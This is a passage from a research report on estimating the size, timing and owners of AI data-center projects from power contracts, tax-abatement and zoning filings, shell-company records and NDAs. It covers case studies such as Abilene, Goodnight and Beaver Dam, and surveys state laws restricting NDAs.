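| September 2024 | Constellation, restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 835 MW | Data centers somewhere in PJM |
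| March 2025 | Williams, new gas plants in Ohio | Meta | 400 MW | Campus in New Albany |
| June 2025 | Constellation, Clinton nuclear plant, Illinois | Meta | 1,121 MW | No particular site |
| June 2025 | Talen, Susquehanna nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | Amazon | 1,920 MW | Campus beside the plant and other sites in Pennsylvania |

The Clinton nuclear plant was already running and will continue to supply the local grid, so Meta's contract for its power does not imply a new load nearby. An observer who added the contract's 1,121 MW to Meta's planned computing capacity could easily count the same cluster twice, once from the contract and once from the records of the cluster's site.

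### What sellers disclose

A public company in the United States has to report a major contract to its investors, usually within four business days. A deal that is routine for an AI developer can still be major for the power company. Talen valued its 2025 agreement with Amazon at $18 billion in revenue over the life of the contract, a much larger share of Talen's business than of Amazon's.

Amazon's campus at Susquehanna first became public in March 2024, when Talen told investors that it had sold the site, which had room for 960 MW of data centers, for $650 million. Talen added that Amazon's minimum power commitments would rise in steps of 120 MW over several years, and that Amazon could choose to cap them at 480 MW. ERCOT keeps similar schedules confidential. The commitments were consistent with any total from 480 to 960 MW until a new contract doubled the amount in June 2025.

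Outsiders could also see the near-term size of the site, and the obstacle to it, in FERC's public files. The plant's connection agreement allowed it to supply 300 MW directly to the data center, and PJM asked FERC for permission to raise this to 480 MW. FERC refused in November 2024, and Talen later arranged to send the power through the grid instead.

In March 2025, Williams told investors about a $1.6 billion power project for an unnamed customer with a good credit rating. But in its applications to the Ohio Power Siting Board, it gave the location and identified the customer as an affiliate of Meta.

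FERC also publishes quarterly reports in which wholesale sellers list their contracts, with the buyer, dates, quantity and delivery point. They are tedious to search but can confirm a deal that the companies announced only vaguely. But the delivery point may be a regional trading hub, and if the data center buys through a retail supplier, the listed buyer is the supplier, not the data center. The reports also omit purely financial contracts and sales within ERCOT, where much of the construction is taking place.

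Equipment orders can come earlier than any of these but may not identify the site or the tenant. In January 2025 Chevron, the investment firm Engine No. 1 and the manufacturer GE Vernova announced that they had reserved seven large gas turbines for plants of up to 4 GW to supply data centers. They named three broad regions of the country but no tenant. By November 2026 Chevron was seeking approval for a gas plant for Microsoft in Texas, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, but no one could have identified that site from the original announcement. As with Cleanview's attempt to match Crusoe's turbine orders to Abilene, an order helps size a cluster only when another record links the equipment to a site.

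## Zoning approvals and tax-incentive applications

Local governments make decisions about specific pieces of land, so their files can supply the location that an equipment order or a power contract leaves out. Developers usually ask these governments for permission to build and a lower tax bill. The zoning file shows the layout of the site, and the tax agreement adds the amount of investment, the number of buildings and a deadline.

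### What a developer files to build

If the zoning does not allow a data center, the developer applies for a rezoning or a special permit. It also submits a site plan, a drawing that planners check against the local code. The plan typically shows the buildings, roads, drainage and substation, and how far each is from the property line.

Some zoning codes don't mention data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* describes local governments that respond to a large proposal by classing data centers as an industrial use, subject to special permits, setbacks, noise limits and restrictions on water or cooling. These rules help observers by creating more paperwork. For example, a noise study has to account for the sources of noise, so it may list the chillers and generators outside each building.

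Proposals that reach a city council can be quite specific. The Prologis project in Trenton, Ohio, is a 250 MW data center with four buildings and a substation on 140 acres, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). That is about 1.8 MW per acre, compared with about 3.3 MW for the first two buildings at Abilene, so acreage alone gives only a rough idea of capacity.

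Other plans commit the developer to very little. An Oklahoma project plan (Muskogee County, 2025) includes one data center of about 300,000 square feet in each phase, but the number and size of the buildings are "subject to change".

Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so a rural site there may have no zoning file. Some counties use tax deals to influence development instead. RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development* reports that Floyd County is considering one for a proposed Amazon campus of seven buildings on about 485 acres, and wants the deal to require air cooling to protect groundwater.

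### How a tax abatement works

The tax that a project owes under an abatement is:

tax owed = taxable value × tax rate × (1 − abated share)

Trenton's abatement is 75% for 15 years, so a building worth $100 million would be taxed as if it were worth $25 million.

According to the Texas Comptroller, a city or county in Texas first designates a reinvestment zone after a public hearing. It can then sign a tax abatement agreement with the property owner. The Texas Legislature's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act* requires the agreement to list the kind, number and location of the planned improvements, and to let the government recover the lost tax if the owner fails to build them. Officials need measurable terms to enforce this, so agreements often include a minimum investment, a number of jobs and a completion date.

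What an investment figure includes can depend on which property the agreement covers. Trenton's agreement applies to the value of the buildings. The City of Grand Prairie's *Tax Abatement Policy Guidelines* (2026) apply only to business personal property, which includes equipment such as servers. An investment figure under Trenton's terms could leave out the AI chips, while one under Grand Prairie's could consist mostly of chips.

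### When an outsider could first know

An application usually becomes public the day a hearing notice or council agenda goes up. The Texas act requires 30 days' notice of a meeting on an abatement agreement. The notice must name the property owner and the applicant, identify the zone, and give a general description of the improvements and their estimated cost. For example, the Oldham County Commissioners Court's *Notice of Tax Abatement Consideration* (2024) identifies the applicant as Blockstream Services USA and attaches a map of the site.

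Under the same act, what an applicant tells a local government about its equipment and business activities is confidential until both sides sign the agreement. The state's registry lists the agreement only after that, because the Texas Comptroller's *Add New Abatement* (2024) form asks for a signed copy. Muskogee County's plan, by contrast, leaves the date of the tax agreement blank, so the draft was written before the deal was final.

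Some local governments give outsiders more time. Tucson, Arizona, requires all documents on a data center project to be public 90 days before any public meeting, according to the AI Now Institute's *Transparency*. Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, ends all nondisclosure agreements 90 days before a vote.

A public vote on incentives may not reveal which company is behind the application. *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) reported that Fort Worth approved incentives for a Meta data center before the public knew Meta was involved. The applicant was a shell company called Winner, LLC. The article also reported that Crusoe typically starts local outreach after it has secured land and begun to arrange contractors and financing, so neighbors may well first learn of a project from an agenda item.

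### Turning investment into capacity

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. This gives two conversions:

IT power in GW = investment ÷ $38 billion, if the figure includes the chips

IT power in GW = investment ÷ $12 billion, if it does not

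Estimates of a campus's power capacity based on its announced investment differ by a factor of more than three depending on whether the investment includes chips. For example, Guadalupe County, Texas, approved a tax abatement in April 2026 for a $14.5 billion CloudBurst campus, according to The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026). That amount would pay for about 380 MW of IT power with chips or 1,210 MW without them.

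Abilene is a good test because there are several cost figures for the same buildings.

| Investment figure | Buildings | IT power if chips are included | IT power if they are not | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.4 billion, November 2024 | 2 | 89 MW | 283 MW | 206 MW |
| $15 billion, joint venture | 8 | 395 MW | 1,250 MW | 824 MW |
| $47 billion, May 2025 | 8 | 1,237 MW | 3,917 MW | 824 MW |

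The $15 billion figure comes from Husch Blackwell, the law firm that represented Crusoe in the joint venture to fund the data center. The $3.4 billion and $47 billion figures come from the city's economic development agency. The $3.4 billion and $15 billion probably exclude the chips, which Oracle supplies. The $47 billion almost certainly includes them, since the cost per building rose from $1.7 billion to $5.9 billion in six months. Capacity estimates based on these figures are 37% to 52% too high when the conversion from dollars correctly accounts for whether chips are included, but range from less than half the actual capacity to nearly five times as much when it doesn't.

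State building registrations give a still lower cost. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Abilene's building 3 lists $292 million for new construction, and the department lists $384 million for the interior of building 4. If each of the eight buildings cost the sum of these two figures, the total would be about $5.4 billion, roughly a ninth of the agency's figure. The registrations probably exclude the chips and much of the power and cooling equipment.

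### Abilene's abatement

The tax deal for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, began as an agreement for a bitcoin-mining data center. In December 2021 the city and Taylor County approved a Lancium campus that would start at 200 MW and could expand to over 1 GW, subject to final negotiations, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2021). Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021) gives the investment as $2.4 billion over 20 years, on about 800 acres, with 57 jobs. Someone reading this in 2021 could have learned the location and approximate eventual power of the Stargate site three years before OpenAI announced it, but would have expected the site to be used for bitcoin mining.

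| Date | What became public | Investment | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Lancium campus, 200 MW at first | $2.4 billion | 57 |
| June 2024 | Amendment for a larger campus | Not stated | Not stated |
| November 2024 | Crusoe data center, 998,000 square feet on about 90 acres | $3.4 billion | 100 |
| March 2025 | Up to eight buildings, with a 1 GW substation under construction | Not stated | Not stated |
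| May 2025 | Eight buildings, 4 million square feet | $47 billion | 400 |

The amendment, announced by the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) on 18 June 2024, was the best early warning. It came the month land clearing began, well before the application for the operating permit. Later announcements show how the project grew. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025), each building is expected to bring at least 50 jobs, and the totals of 100 and 400 jobs correspond exactly to two and eight buildings. In this case, the number of jobs was a better guide to growth than the investment, which rose almost fourteenfold while the number of buildings quadrupled.

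On 28 August 2025 the city council took up 14 abatement agreements for individual buildings. Citizen Portal's *City Council approves 14 tax abatement agreements for development projects* (2025) is an automated summary with obvious transcription errors, such as "Landseum" for Lancium. It describes pairs of ten-year agreements. One pair for the first two buildings and one for each of the other six would make seven pairs, or 14 agreements. If the agreements in each pair run one after the other, they cover 20 years, the period used in the development corporation's tax estimates. By the date of the meeting, Crusoe had been building the second phase for months, and by the end of September the first part of the data center was running on Oracle's cloud (Crusoe, 2025). The building-by-building agreements came too late to give outsiders much warning.

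The tenant's name also took time to appear. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024) describes the tenant only as a "Fortune 100" company, which fits Oracle but not OpenAI. A later account by the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) names Oracle.

### Goodnight's abatement

Crusoe submitted tax abatement papers to Armstrong County in August 2024, according to Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*. Construction began nine months later, and Google announced a data center in the county in November 2025. The county published at least part of the deal on its website. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026) links to an agreement there for the second phase, in a folder for November 2024.

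New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that the early documents described a $29 billion, 1,030 MW campus, with up to 530 MW in four buildings and another 500 MW in three. The documents stated the capacity, so nobody had to infer it from the investment. Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power would have given 967 MW, which is 6% too low if the 1,030 MW is facility power. It probably is, because the first four buildings would average 132.5 MW each, closer to Abilene's 147 MW of facility power per building than to its 103 MW of IT power, and Cleanview found that the original designs matched Stargate's.

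Crusoe then changed the plan. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026), which uses both the original and the amended agreement, projects six buildings with 1,006 MW of IT power. At Abilene's ratio of facility power to IT power, the campus would need about 1,440 MW, roughly 40% more than in the early papers, even with one fewer building. Baxtel's *Crusoe* lists the later four buildings as larger, at about 805,000 square feet each, compared with about 485,000 for each of the first two.

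It is still unclear how the final investment will compare with the promised $29 billion. Epoch AI's figure of $38.1 billion is an estimate from its own cost model, based on projected capacity, not a record of what Crusoe or Google spent. Satellite images from February 2026 showed two buildings constructed and four under way, but no chips were running when Epoch AI updated its page in July.

Epoch AI also used the agreement's deadline of the end of 2027, along with a state filing for the sixth building and the pace of construction at Abilene, to project that all six buildings would be operating by October 2027. According to the state filings, building 1 would be finished by 12 September 2026, but Epoch AI judged from images that it would not be operational until about mid-December. An amendment to the county papers showed that the site would have gas turbines and batteries. The amendment came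 about two months before Crusoe applied for the turbines' air permit in January 2026.

The design was a poor indicator of the tenant, since an observer who recognized the Stargate buildings could easily have assumed that Goodnight was for OpenAI. Google has confirmed to Cleanview that it is working with Crusoe on the site, and New Project Media reports that Crusoe agreed to sell the site to Google. Epoch AI had read both agreements and still labeled Google's ownership "speculative" in July 2026, which suggests that neither agreement establishes whether Google owns the site.

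### Minimums and ambitions

An applicant that may have to repay its tax savings has a reason to promise little. In 2026, Haskell County, Texas, signed an agreement with a Crusoe company for a project whose first phase would cost "approximately $1 billion". Another Haskell County data center agreement, for a zone designated in June 2025, has the same wording, so the phrase looks like standard text and probably shouldn't be converted to megawatts. At Epoch AI's rates, $1 billion would pay for between 26 and 83 MW. Even a specific figure can mislead. According to The Texas Spur's *$20.5M tax abatement paves way for Galaxy growth in Dickens County*, Galaxy Digital's abatement covers a $1 billion phase of 200 MW, which is more than twice the top of that range.

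When a tax break grows with the investment, applicants gain from stating a high figure. Grand Prairie offers its maximum abatement of 65% to projects above $2 billion, so a developer close to that amount has a reason to round up. Development agencies also tend to announce ambitious figures, since they want credit for the whole campus and may count buildings that have no tenant. A minimum commitment with a repayment clause is therefore better evidence of what a developer will build than the total in a press release, though the finished project may be far larger than the minimum.

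Neither approval nor refusal settles a project's future. Guadalupe County turned down CloudBurst's abatement in February 2026 and granted it in April. Goldenstein and Foxhall report that Hood County commissioners approved a letter supporting a tax waiver for an unnamed company in 2025, then unanimously withdrew it in January after a public outcry. Tenants can also change. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest in the expansion next to Stargate Abilene before Microsoft took it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026).

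Some incentive records would be more informative than an abatement, but they are not public. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25% state sales tax on necessary equipment, as San Angelo LIVE!'s *The San Angelo Data Center Will Qualify for a Huge Tax Incentive* explains. If the state published how much each project saved, an outsider could divide that amount by 0.0625 to find what the project actually spent on equipment, including chips, rather than what it promised to spend. Savings of $1 billion would mean $16 billion of purchases. But Texas withholds each data center's savings as proprietary and discloses only the total cost of the exemption, more than $3.2 billion over two years.

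## How developers avoid or delay disclosure

Developers create much of the secrecy around a new site, although Texas also withholds how much each data center saves in sales tax. Developers start before they apply for anything. They may ask officials and landowners to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar the signers from revealing a project's details. They may also set up a company with an unfamiliar name to sign the papers, and secure land through options before buying it. These practices are generally legal, and other industries use them too. In the best-documented cases, they kept a project quiet for six months to two years, and the name of the company behind the project usually came out last.

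### What an NDA requires

In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm. One of them said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but refused to name it. If Grosser had signed an NDA, he could have learned something about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but not the company's name until the company announced its role. He refused. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes the offer as part of an NBC News investigation.

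Developers also ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Mason County's attorney said he signed one because elected officials had no other way to stay informed about the company's plans.

Nondisclosure agreements with local governments can last for years after the first proposal, according to records NBC News obtained. Many require the government to release as little as records law allows and to notify the company before releasing anything, so it can try to stop the release. One in West Memphis, Arkansas, requires the city to claim every available exemption from disclosure, Quartz reports.

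NDAs often define confidential information loosely. One between Amazon and Pennsylvania's economic development secretary covers anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential", according to Huangpu's *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*. An official who cannot tell what such a clause covers has a reason to say nothing. In Pima County, Arizona, Supervisor Matt Heinz said he did not know an NDA applied to him until a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it by talking to a newspaper.

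An NDA does not override a public records law. The lawyer for Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, told a developer that its NDA was unenforceable for this reason, but the chair of the county board signed it anyway. However, the records law may itself protect the company. Kentucky exempts records about where a business might locate until the business's interest is public. Officials there used this exemption to deny requests from a Mason County resident and NBC News, so a ban on NDAs would not have released those records.

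### How common NDAs are

The figure on NDAs that news reports cite most often comes from Virginia. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent records requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Some reports, including Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, give the result as 25 of 31 projects rather than localities.

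The difference matters because a locality with many projects has many chances to sign an NDA. If each locality had three projects (an invented number), and each project independently had a 42% chance of an NDA, about 80% of localities would have at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.42)³ ≈ 0.80

The study shows that most Virginia localities with data centers have signed an NDA at some point, but the share of projects covered by one could be much lower. Bonds thinks the count of localities is too low, because some localities may define an NDA in a way that keeps it out of the public record.

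NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in a majority of them, officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. The sample covers more of the country than the Virginia study, but Kainz does not give the exact number or explain how NBC News chose the proposals. The sample may overstate how common these practices are, because reporters tend to hear about projects that residents are fighting, and residents often object to secrecy.

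The news organization Spotlight PA used records requests to find at least eight NDAs for data center projects in Pennsylvania. Township supervisors, county commissioners and a state cabinet secretary had signed them with companies including Amazon Web Services, Vantage and QTS. The practice therefore reaches every level of government in the state, but Spotlight PA does not say how many projects had no NDA, so its findings don't show how common the practice is.

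Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, looked at all seven major data center projects pending in Wisconsin in early 2026 and found NDAs in four. Two of the other three communities confirmed in response to records requests that they had not signed any.

In Louisiana, Type Investigations and the Gulf States Newsroom found at least 50 public officials who had signed NDAs with the state's economic development agency since Governor Jeff Landry took office in 2024. No elected official had signed one with the agency in the previous governor's last four years. These NDAs cover all kinds of projects, including a steel mill and a golf tournament, so they can't be used to count data centers. Meta also required everyone in the Hyperion negotiations to sign its own agreement.

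Together, these counts suggest that somewhat more than half of large data center projects involve an NDA with a public body. The 80% figure is for localities, so it probably should not be applied to projects.

### Shell companies, options and go-betweens

A shell company holds land or permits so that the real owner's name does not appear. Delaware and Nevada let people form one without disclosing its owners or directors, according to Quartz. Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, two Delaware companies managed by the same man, fronted for projects in Arkansas that turned out to be Google's. Willowbend applied for permits.

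Land contracts can keep even the shell company out of the property records for a while. In Mason County, 18 of the 20 landowners who received offers agreed to sell if the project goes ahead. Their names stay on the deeds until the sale, as with the three-year option that McEowen describes. The county's industrial development authority administers the contracts, and at least one family signed with the authority, so a landowner could agree to sell without knowing who would end up with the land.

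The secrecy may end when the deed is recorded. The chair of the Schuylkill County board told Spotlight PA that the only confidential thing he had learned under his NDA was that Amazon would use the data center, and that everybody knew this once the deed was recorded. If Amazon had bought the land through an obscure shell company, the deed would have shown the sale but not Amazon's involvement.

A deed is weak evidence of when a developer will build. Quartz, citing the consultancy McKinsey, reports that technology companies and developers practice "land banking", buying land five, seven or even ten years before they build. A purchase may therefore be for construction in the 2030s.

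Shell companies also became slightly harder for the federal government to trace in March 2025, when the Treasury's financial crimes bureau dropped the rule that US companies report their real owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. The change removed a potentially useful source for any government agency that wanted to monitor AI construction. It didn't affect journalists or rivals, because the ownership database was never open to the public.

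### How Beaver Dam's data center stayed unknown

Meta is building a $1 billion data center on 520 acres in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000. Wisconsin Watch reconstructed how the project moved through local government:

| Date | Event | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | The city's development corporation signs an NDA with Balloonist LLC | Nothing; the NDA bars disclosing that the project exists |
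| July 2024 | City council votes 12–0 for an agreement with Degas LLC | The name Degas; no mention of a data center in the agenda or minutes |
| November 2024 | Council creates a special tax district for the project | "Data center" in the agreement, but not in the agenda or minutes |
| February 2025 | Development corporation announces a "potential data center project" | The purpose, but not the company |
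| April 2025 | A news report identifies Meta as the likely company | The probable name |
| December 2025 | Meta confirms its involvement | The name |

The public heard of a data center after 14 months, Meta's name appeared in the news after 16, and Meta confirmed its involvement after two years. The council voted in public, but the agendas gave nobody a reason to attend. Someone who read the tax agreement rather than the agenda would probably have found the data center three months before the announcement.

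Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, told Wisconsin Watch that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the project would happen, and that the city had been as transparent as it could be. That may be a fair defense of the first few months, but by November 2024 the city was creating a tax district to help fund the project.

Balloonist also signed an NDA with the city of Menomonie in February 2024. Two months later, the city council changed its land-use rules so that "warehousing" included data centers. The city announced a $1.6 billion proposal 15 months after that change, so a small edit to a zoning definition can be an early clue. Developers who reuse a shell company also take a risk, because anyone who identifies it in one city can search for it in others.

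Officials can keep a project quiet without an NDA. Village staff in DeForest were discussing strategy with the developer QTS and the local utility seven months before they announced the proposal. According to one email, it would be difficult to seek approvals without disclosing any details.

A few months of secrecy matter much more when a company builds quickly. Beaver Dam's data center is due to open in 2027, so outsiders had almost two years' warning even after 14 months of secrecy. At its first Memphis site, xAI had its first computers running only about four months after choosing the factory. In *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the watchdog group Public Citizen, Noël says that Memphis officials had signed NDAs and that residents learned of the project weeks before it began operating.

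### Tracing a shell company to Meta

In November 2025 the city commission in Piqua, Ohio, used an emergency resolution to speed up approval of a 600-acre data center code-named Project Klondike. The developer was J5 LLC, a Delaware company, and the city's NDA prohibited officials from naming its owner. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identifies the owner from publicly searchable corporate filings.

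J5 had also registered in Nevada, where its annual filing listed an address at 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building in Meta's headquarters complex. The filing named David Kling as manager, and Facebook had listed him as its deputy general counsel in a 2021 securities filing. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook, but these two details leave little doubt that it is behind J5.

The reporters then looked for other companies linked to the same people. Pamela Gregorski, who works for a firm that incorporates companies for clients, had signed J5's registrations in Ohio and Nevada. The database OpenCorporates listed her as an officer of 78 companies. Hunterbrook linked six of them to data centers. Four were already confirmed as Meta's, including Laidley LLC, the electricity customer at Hyperion. The other two were J5 and Hatchbo LLC.

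A shared signatory is much weaker evidence than a headquarters address. Gregorski's employer has many clients, and 72 of her 78 companies had no known link to data centers. Hunterbrook therefore treats Hatchbo's connection to Meta as unconfirmed. The search also missed two other Meta data center companies whose filings contain Gregorski's name, because OpenCorporates did not list her for them.

The evidence is stronger for DB Stu LLC, which proposed a data center in Mount Orab, Ohio. Gregorski incorporated it on the same day as Balloonist. DB Stu's filings also name Toreak Acquisition Corp., an intermediary that appears in the papers of Laidley and other Meta companies. DB Stu's NDA is almost identical to J5's. Any one of these links could be a coincidence, but all three together probably are not.

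This method depends on the company being careless or reusing its lawyers and paperwork. A developer that hired a different agent for each site and used no headquarters address would be much harder to trace. Hunterbrook could confirm some of its matches only because other Meta shell companies had already been exposed.

### Power that bypasses the grid

A developer that generates all of its own electricity files no large-load request with a utility, so its site may never appear in a grid operator's totals. But it still needs air permits for its turbines and generators, which outsiders can usually see, unlike large-load requests.

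Temporary turbines ran without air permits at xAI's sites, and minor permits in Texas require no public notice. When a site splits its power between the grid and its own turbines, the record for each source understates the site's size, as the first turbine permit at Abilene did.

Equipment suppliers can reveal a power plant even earlier. In February 2026 Hatchbo signed a ten-year rental agreement for 500 MW of generating equipment with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, the company that supplies xAI's turbines. Solaris reported the deal in a securities filing that described Hatchbo as an affiliate of a global technology company in AI computing. Hatchbo registered in Arkansas the same month, but the state's environmental agency had no permit applications when Hunterbrook asked for them. An outsider could therefore learn the equipment's capacity, and perhaps the state, before any permit existed.

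In Mason County, the developer chose grid power, and the utility's records revealed the project's approximate size and final date, which the NDAs were meant to keep secret. Documents from the East Kentucky Power Cooperative in July 2025 show that a new customer asked for transmission upgrades to serve a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. That load is nearly twice the facility power planned for the eight buildings at Abilene. The county would not identify the company.

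### What each practice hides

The delays below are examples from documented cases, and a determined developer could manage longer ones.

| Practice | What it hides | Example of the delay | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA with officials | Name and size, sometimes the project's existence | 6 months in Hermantown, Minnesota; 2 years in Pine Island, Minnesota | Records requests, leaks, utility filings |
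| Shell company | Name | 16 months in Beaver Dam | Corporate filings in other states |
| Land option | Buyer and planned purchase | Up to 3 years in McEowen's example | Deed or land-use application |
| Code name or vague land use | That the project is a data center | 11 months in Beaver Dam | Agreements and zoning definitions |
| On-site power | Size, in grid records | Until the air permit application | Air permits, suppliers' securities filings |
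| Withholding the tenant | Who will use the computers | Beyond the zoning application in Limerick, Pennsylvania | Lease or announcement |

The Hermantown project combined several of these practices. Early planning documents called it Project Loon, and county commissioners knew of it six months before the public, according to *Want an AI data center in your city?* (Haug, 2025). In October 2025 its power use and the company's name were still secret, although the plan for 1.8 million square feet of buildings had reached the permitting stage. An environmental group obtained hundreds of pages of correspondence through a records request. The company later turned out to be Google, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*. On another Minnesota project, a Meta employee attended public meetings and wrote to officials under the alias "Ken Confidential", a state senator recalled.

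In some cases the developer may not yet have a tenant to disclose. The lawyer for a proposed data center in Limerick told township supervisors that he was "not at liberty to disclose" possible users. He also said that several companies were interested and that one would become a partner after the zoning approval. If this is true, even a complete file could not have named the tenant.

### Why companies want secrecy, and what critics reply

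Landowners may raise their prices when they learn that a rich company needs their property. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company used dummy corporations to buy more than 27,000 acres in Florida at an average of $182 an acre. Prices in the area rose more than tenfold after the company was revealed as the buyer. Jonathon Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce argued in 2026 that projects made up of many parcels are especially vulnerable to price increases, since each remaining owner can hold out for more.

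Quartz also cites farmland in central Ohio, which rose from $30,000 an acre to more than $150,000 when it was rezoned for data centers. But that increase reflects the new zoning at least as much as the identity of any buyer. Even if secrecy saved the whole $120,000 an acre on a 1,000-acre site, the $120 million would be 0.4% of the $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of facility power. The risk that one owner blocks the site is probably a better argument for secrecy than the price of the land. Both arguments are much weaker once the developer has options on all the parcels.

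Competition between developers could justify keeping a project secret for longer. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition told Wisconsin Watch that a company does not want its competitors to know where it is going, what it is doing or "what pace I'm doing it at". For AI developers, the pace of construction may be the most sensitive of these. But a large competitor can afford to search corporate filings and utility records, as Hunterbrook did, and most residents cannot, so NDAs with local officials may hide more from residents than from competitors.

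Officials also use NDAs when they bargain. Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, said that companies do not want states to know each other's offers, and that NDAs let her agency bring more officials into the talks early. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, replied that this secrecy drives up the subsidies. He argued that bids for Amazon's second headquarters reached billions of dollars because no city or state knew what the others had offered. Louisiana might well gain by hiding its bid from other states, but it loses by not seeing theirs, while the company sees every bid.

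Wes Cummins, who runs the data center company Applied Digital, gave a legal reason for asking officials to sign NDAs. The company is publicly traded, so a planned campus can be inside information, and an NDA warns officials not to trade on it. This explains keeping a project confidential until the company tells its investors, but it would not justify withholding an environmental study after the announcement, as happened at Applied Digital's site in Boyce, Louisiana.

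Critics object to NDAs mainly because elected officials answer to voters. Craig High, a township supervisor in Pennsylvania, refused to sign one because he opposed keeping a developer's plans from his constituents. He also warned other officials that signing could get them sued, either for breaking the agreement by talking or for breaching their legal duties by staying silent. In FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, Bonds accepts that NDAs are common in economic development but says they are a greater concern when a project could use as much energy as a whole county.

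West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs. Officials posted the signed deal, land appraisals, and water and power agreements on the parish website. The parish president, Kenny Havard, thinks NDAs make sense only when a company shares proprietary information, not for land sales and tax incentives. The project undercuts the claim that such deals cannot happen without NDAs, though it doesn't prove that every developer would accept these terms.

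Developers can also lose a site because of secrecy. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the backers of a 440-acre project withdrew after residents revolted, and the city then banned data center construction for a year. The mayor, who had signed an NDA, said he had pleaded with the developers for months to let him share details.

### Which limits on NDAs are law

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against data center NDAs, but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature by 21 August 2026 (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). No statewide ban covering local governments had clearly become law by early December.

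| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Ban for state and local agencies, for data centers of 100 MW or more | Passed the legislature in June; signature not confirmed |
| Florida | Disclosure of development agreements after a 12-month exemption | Law |
| Oklahoma | Notice of land purchases by large electricity customers | Passed the legislature in 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Governor's ban for agencies he oversees | In force since August |
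| Pennsylvania | Ban for all public agencies | Approved by a Senate committee; not known to be law |
| Pennsylvania | Tax exemption only for data centers without NDAs | Passed the House; not known to be law |
| New Jersey | Ban that also covers agreements with land sellers | Passed the Senate in October; not known to be law |
| North Dakota | Ban for state and local agencies | Rejected in September |
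| Pima County, Arizona | NDAs expire 90 days before a vote | In force |

The NDA ban in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would not apply to data centers smaller than 100 MW, but that threshold is low enough to include all the AI clusters in the main cases here. The House passed the bill 37 to 3 on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). Governor Matt Meyer signed a package of energy bills in late August, according to WGMD's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation*, but the package did not include the NDA ban.

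Florida and Oklahoma took narrower approaches, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). Florida's law limits secrecy to twelve months, which is shorter than the delay in Beaver Dam but long enough to have covered the whole construction of xAI's first cluster. Oklahoma's bill requires a large electricity customer to notify the state utility commission, the county and adjacent owners within 60 days of buying land. Because the deadline runs from the purchase, a developer could still hold an option to buy land in secret for years.

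Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed his order on 18 August. It bars the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs for data centers, requires more disclosure and removes AI data centers from the state's fast-track permitting, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*. It does not bind the counties and townships that signed some of the agreements Spotlight PA found. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1408 Printer's Number 1891* (2026) would apply to public agencies more broadly. A committee had sent it to the full Senate by the start of October, according to NCPA Staff's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026).

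New Jersey's bill is unusual because it covers private land deals. Applicants would have to attest that they had made no secrecy agreement with the seller, and an agency could not approve a project that broke this rule, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). The bill would not stop a shell company from buying the land.

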